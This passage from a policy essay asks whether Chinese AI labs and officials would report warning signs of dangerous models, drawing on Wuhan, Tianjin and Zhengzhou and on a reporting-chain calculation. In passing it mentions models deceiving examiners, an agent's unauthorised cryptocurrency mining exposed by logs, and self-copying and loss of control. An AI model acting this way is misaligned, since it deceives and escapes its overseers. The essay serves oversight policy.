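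The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account stressed keeping AI under human control. Xi had used similar words in Washington. AI was also a major topic at the United Nations in the month of Xi's visit, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

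The channel is meant for incidents, so neither side has to use it for warning signs. The announcement did not set out what either side must report, or how soon. In 2020 the International Health Regulations defined what countries had to report and set a 24-hour deadline, and China still gave the WHO little more than it had to. Reporting an AI incident to Washington would be harder, because it could show a rival how capable a Chinese model is and where its defences are weak. Beijing would find it easiest to use the channel when the danger threatened both countries and the culprit was a criminal group. Asia Society similarly thought that joint work against malicious users in the cyber, biological and chemical fields had better prospects than proposals about loss of control.

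China's government can also pass on only what it has been told. If a Chinese lab's AI agent broke into an American company and the lab did not tell the CAC, Chinese diplomats would have nothing to send through the channel. The US government would probably hear of it first from the American company.

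## How far the disasters predict honest reporting of AI warning signs

Several American writers expect, based on past disasters, that Chinese labs and officials will hide early signs of danger from AI. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War resulted from poor safety and "authoritarian crisis bungling" at an obscure power station, while the arms race drew most of the attention.

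In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley argues that China has a loose safety culture and that the state encourages "disaster amnesia", which helps keep the public unusually optimistic about AI. People who warned about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 faced harassment and detention, so a potential whistleblower can expect a large backlash and little effect. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, concludes that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to begin in China, partly because the government censors information about accidents. Freedom House's *Beijing Covered Up COVID-19 Once. It Could Happen Again* describes the political system as "designed to cover up failure and exaggerate success".

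These writers reason from famous failures, so their argument has the same selection problem as one based on the three disasters. The CNAS work also predates most of China's rules on reporting AI incidents. "Disaster amnesia" overstates the case, because Chinese reporters exposed much of Ruihai's misconduct within about a week and the State Council disclosed the hidden deaths in Zhengzhou.

Past failures help predict how AI warning signs would be reported only if the people who learn of a dangerous model would have similar reasons to hide it, and in several ways they would. A bad test result might mean a dangerous model or a badly designed test, and anyone who wants to wait can ask for more proof, as experts did in Wuhan. A developer that delays a release may lose users to its rivals. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal analysis that describes the Chinese government as policymaker, investor,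 supplier, customer and regulator of AI. That is a wider conflict of interest than the Tianjin Port Group had as both operator and safety supervisor. Before a release, regulators depend largely on the developer's own account of its model, as Tianjin's regulators depended on assessors whom Ruihai had chosen.

### The case for expecting candour

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI, collects similar statements. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". An official who hid evidence of such a loss would be defying Xi on a subject he had raised in public. The Communist Party also has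 its own reasons to fear losing control of a model, because it puts so much weight on control.

Reporting a warning sign should also carry a smaller penalty than reporting a disaster. Zhengzhou's officials hid deaths that their own mistakes had helped to cause, but a team that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model has hurt nobody and can still fix it. In the earlier example with invented penalties, officials were better off hiding a disaster if the chance of discovery was below 40%. If the penalty for an honest report drops from 4 to 1 and the extra penalty for hiding stays at 6, the team is better off hiding the warning sign only if that chance is below about 14%.

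There are few frontier developers, so a regulator in Beijing can know each of them, which nobody could do for every hospital and chemical yard in China. Outsiders can also test many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights. According to Yang, the discovery of infected travellers in Thailand and Japan in January 2020 alerted Chinese decision-makers as well as foreign ones. A foreign lab that finds a dangerous ability in a downloaded model could also alert both.

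China's disease reporting system also has a better record than its failure in Wuhan suggests. China spent 730 million yuan on it after SARS, and Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC, thinks it worked well in its early years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why did China's multimillion-dollar early warning system fail?* Hospitals and laboratories used it to report H7N9 bird flu in 2013.

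This is a serious argument, but each part of it has a weakness. Yang recounts that in January 2018 Xi also called on officials to guard against major infectious diseases such as SARS. The national legislature then inspected disease control in eight provinces and regions and found weak frontline agencies and poor coordination between departments. Less than two years later, local officials kept news of the Wuhan outbreak out of the national reporting system. A general call for early warnings evidently does not protect someone who reports specific bad news at an awkward time.

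When a warning sign has no victims, people have less to lose by reporting it but are also less likely to be caught hiding it. Relatives in Zhengzhou knew who was missing, whereas a deleted test result leaves no bereaved family to complain. In the example above, hiding the result is still more advantageous than reporting it if the chance of discovery is only 5%. Outsiders can test published weights only after release, when nobody can recall the copies, and they cannot test a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

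### From the engineer to the firm's managers

The doctors in Wuhan are the closest precedents. Zhang Jixian and Ai Fen alerted their superiors, while Ai and Li Wenliang got into trouble after their warnings spread more widely. These cases predict that engineers who recognise a danger will usually tell their managers, and that they will get into trouble if they tell anyone else.

The comparison may be too hopeful, because AI warning signs may be harder to see. Zhang's patients were visibly ill, while a developer may never run the test that would reveal a dangerous ability. Unlike a virus, a model might also behave differently when it is being examined. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI. If they do, engineers could report everything they see and still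 miss the most important sign.

The hospital in Tianshui, where staff altered blood readings instead of repeating the tests, is a less encouraging precedent. An engineer under pressure to finish an evaluation could similarly discard a surprising result as an error without meaning to hide anything.

### From the firm to the regulator

Ruihai registered no major hazard, and the owners of the Liushenyu coal mine left tunnels off its maps. Both cases predict that a firm will keep quiet when an honest report could stop its business. A Chinese AI developer could often legally keep a bad test result to itself, because the CAC's measures define an incident as an event that "causes harm" to networks, information systems or data, as translated in DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025).

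Western incident rules have much the same gap. Gomez, Harré and colleagues found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, developers mostly have to report an incident only if it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the removal of a model's weights from the developer's control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. So if a Chinese firm kept a warning sign to itself, the failing would not be unique to China.

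Ruihai is also a poor model for Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its owners had disguised their shareholdings and lacked permission to operate, so an accurate report would have incriminated them. A frontier developer is well known, must register its public services, and expects to deal with the same regulators for years. A frightening test result does not prove that the developer broke any rule. Chinese technology firms also know from the Log4j affair that a ministry may punish them for not informing it.

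Voluntary promises have been a weak guide to what Chinese developers disclose. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight failed to do so, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) and five of the 17 others. Three companies are a tiny sample, and a firm that publishes no policy may still talk to its regulator. But the record suggests that Chinese developers will report what the rules clearly require and not much more, so the lack of a rule on test results is important.

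### From officials to the top leadership

Wuhan officials issued denials to visiting experts, and Zhengzhou officials hid deaths. These cases predict that an official with an uncertain warning about a valued local AI firm will ask for more evidence before telling Beijing, especially if an important political meeting is near.

Territorial management is less of an obstacle to reporting AI warning signs. People all over China use the same models, so no single mayor is responsible for a dangerous one. Several central bodies also watch AI, including the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security. An official who withholds a warning therefore risks another agency hearing it from someone else, as the industry ministry did with the Log4j flaw.

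However, central agencies can have the same conflict of interest as a mayor. If the CAC had accepted a chatbot's security assessment and then learned that the model could help attack a power grid, reporting this to the leadership would raise the question of why it had allowed the service to launch.

It is also unclear which agency should make that report. The Emergency Response Law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that occur suddenly and may cause serious harm. AI could cause any of the last three. China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not clearly fill this role. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, not a new agency, and finds its exact relationship with the government unclear.

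The association's leaders do have useful connections. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan is an important adviser to the State Council. A prominent AI scientist with friends in the labs might get past official denials, as Zhong Nanshan did in Wuhan. But Zhong arrived more than three weeks after a laboratory had identified the virus, so an informal route like this works best as a backup.

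### From Beijing to the public and other countries

The precedents for this link are mixed. Beijing held back the COVID-19 genome in January 2020 and its own estimate of infections in December 2022, but it announced H7N9 bird flu within two days of identifying it and warned openly about OpenClaw. It seems more willing to publicise a danger when the news does not threaten stability or embarrass a Chinese institution. So it would probably warn the public about a foreign AI agent, but handle a fault in a leading Chinese model privately and tell other governments late.

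It might sometimes be enough for the government to act without telling the public. The China Project's *'China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for six key days'* mentions commentators who defended Beijing's silence in January 2020 on the grounds that the government was acting quickly behind the scenes. That defence works better for an unreleased AI model than for an epidemic, since the government can order one firm to stop and the public has no precautions to take. Once the firm has released the model, or a thief has copied it, secrecy again puts people at risk.

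The outlook is worse for foreign governments. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that the US and China both put national advantage before cooperation, and that the politics and economics of AI now make international coordination close to impossible, so governments should prepare for a crisis and plan how to use it. Unofficial contacts are more encouraging. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Chinese and American experts have kept discussing loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks despite the rivalry. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren's *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) describes how three Americans travelled to China weeks before the May 2026 summit in Beijing to argue that loss of control was a shared danger. Such talks can settle what terms mean and whom to call, but the experts involved may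 not have seen the labs' test results.

### How much an outsider can infer from silence

If the leadership in Beijing hears of no serious AI warning sign for a year, either there was none or someone failed to pass one on. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the likelihood of each depends on the links between the lab and the leadership.

Assume a 20% chance that a serious sign arises in a given year. The news must pass from engineer to managers, from firm to regulator and from officials to the top leadership. The three links are independent, each passes the news with probability *r*, and nobody sends a false report. The chance that a silent year hid a serious sign is then

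0.2 × (1 − *r*³) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × *r*³).

It is easier to see in 1,000 imaginary years, of which 200 contain a serious sign.

| Assumption | Years in which a sign went unreported | All silent years | Chance that a silent year hid a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link passes the news 95% of the time | 29 | 829 | 3.4% |
| Each link passes it 70% of the time | 131 | 931 | 14% |
| Each link passes it 70% of the time, and a separate channel catches half of what they miss | 66 | 866 | 7.6% |

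If the links are reliable, a year without warnings lowers the leadership's estimate from 20% to 3.4%, which is reassuring. If each link passes on warnings only 70% of the time, the estimate falls only to 14%. Each link would seem fairly honest on its own, but two-thirds of serious signs would never reach the leadership.

The separate channel helps more than perfecting any one link. If one of the three links always passed on the news while the others stayed at 70%, the chance that a silent year hid a sign would fall only to about 11%. But the second channel helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If managers who suppress a report can also silence the people who would use the other channel, the chance rises back towards 14%.

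The estimate also depends on the other assumptions. If the links tend to work or fail together, so that 70% of signs get through all three, there is a 7% chance that a serious sign occurred in a year with no reports. If the links are unreliable and fail independently, and more dangerous models raise the initial chance of a serious sign from 20% to 50%, that chance is 40%. So a year with no reports becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

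None of the disasters shows the true value of *r*. The studies of accident deaths and air pollution measured distorted figures, not the share of warnings that reached the next level. The odds are slightly worse still for a foreign government, because the news also has to pass the fourth link. If each of the four links passes on 70% of warnings, the chance that a sign was hidden is 16% after a year without reports.

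### Which remedies would repair which link

**Protected direct reporting** would help most with the first three links, because an engineer could go around a reluctant manager or local official. China's law on public health emergencies, in force since November 2025, offers a model. Hospitals and their staff must report an actual or possible emergency through the direct reporting system within two hours. Testing laboratories must tell the local disease control centre within two hours, a duty that would have covered the commercial laboratories that found the COVID-19 virus. People are not legally liable if their reports turn out to be false alarms, and nobody may interfere with a report. Once the centre has checked a report, local health officials must tell the national health authorities as well as their own government.

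The revised infectious disease law adds a category for sudden diseases of unknown cause. A similar category for AI would let engineers report unexplained or dangerous model behaviour to the CAC in Beijing before anyone had suffered harm or agreed on the cause.

The health law protects only reports to the authorities, so Li Wenliang's message to classmates would probably still fall outside it, and the local government still decides whether to warn the public. A hospital that conceals an emergency can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, though in serious cases the hospital and its staff can lose their licences. The larger problem is that Wuhan's hospitals had a direct reporting system in 2019 and bypassed it. Yang thinks much will depend on whether leaders at several levels are willing to hear bad news early. An AI engineer would also need protection from dismissal, which immunity from legal liability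 does not provide.

**Automatic logs** make reporting depend less on individual courage. Firewall alarms and activity records exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining, and they existed before any researcher had decided whether to mention it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power monitor their machines for signs of an AI copying itself without permission. This would give regulators a source of information outside the developer, unless the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Alibaba.

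Logs can preserve what happened in a test, but they do not ensure that a firm runs the test. Like China's automated pollution monitors, they also need to be kept by someone with no reason to tamper with them. Sending a copy of the records to an outside body as they are created would make them harder to delete later, although developers would worry about trade secrets.

**Outside testing** addresses the weakest part of the link between firm and regulator, which is the reliance on the firm's own account. Zhang and colleagues propose making their tests a condition of registering a generative AI service. Regulators could require firms to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and submit the results. The idea has a Chinese precedent, since a February 2024 draft of the security requirements for generative AI included an instruction for developers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves,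 write malicious software or help to make biological or chemical weapons.

If developers ran those tests themselves, regulators would still depend on their honesty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing can lead to underreporting. The cases of Ruihai's assessors and the captured pollution monitors suggest that a regulator should choose and pay the testers, and stop them from selling other services to the firms they test. A test at registration would also come too late for a model that had already caused trouble inside the lab. Outside testing still looks like the most useful single addition for China, because it can find dangers the developer missed as well as those it hid.

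**Leniency for prompt disclosure** reduces the penalty for honest reporting without reducing the penalty for hiding. In the example with invented penalties, if honest reporters faced half the penalty, they would benefit from hiding a disaster only when the chance of discovery was below 20%, instead of 40%. The CAC's measures already offer firms similar leniency for incidents. Extending it to test results would encourage firms to report them to the regulator, and extending it to officials would encourage them to report problems to the leadership. But a regulator cannot compensate a developer for the users it loses by delaying a model, so leniency will help least where the commercial stakes are highest.

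**Blameless reviews** look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. International aviation rules, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent, require investigators to examine near misses this way. Such reviews would suit honest mistakes by engineers, like assuming that ROME's alarms came from a badly configured network. They would be harder to adopt in the Chinese government, where State Council investigations exist partly to assign blame. Keeping the two kinds of inquiry separate might work for near misses, when nobody has died and the public is not demanding punishment. Deliberate concealment would still need a penalty, because otherwise a blameless review would protect the people who hid the problem.

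None of these measures requires Beijing to tell other countries. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy brief, recommends voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reports within 48 hours. These terms might reduce each government's fear of embarrassment. But the proposal would not cover dangerous test results, because it applies only to incidents that have already caused death or serious injury to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or more than an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure.

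Gomez and colleagues' proposed rules for international escalation cover some warning signs through a short list of events that count even without confirmed harm: a model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of its weights from the developer's control, or the developer losing control of it. They took the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. A fixed list leaves officials less room to ask for more proof, but warnings can still be excluded. When Gomez and colleagues applied their full set of rules to ten incidents, three were dismissed, including one in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. A list can also miss a new threat, as COVID-19 was not yet on any list when China began dealing with it.
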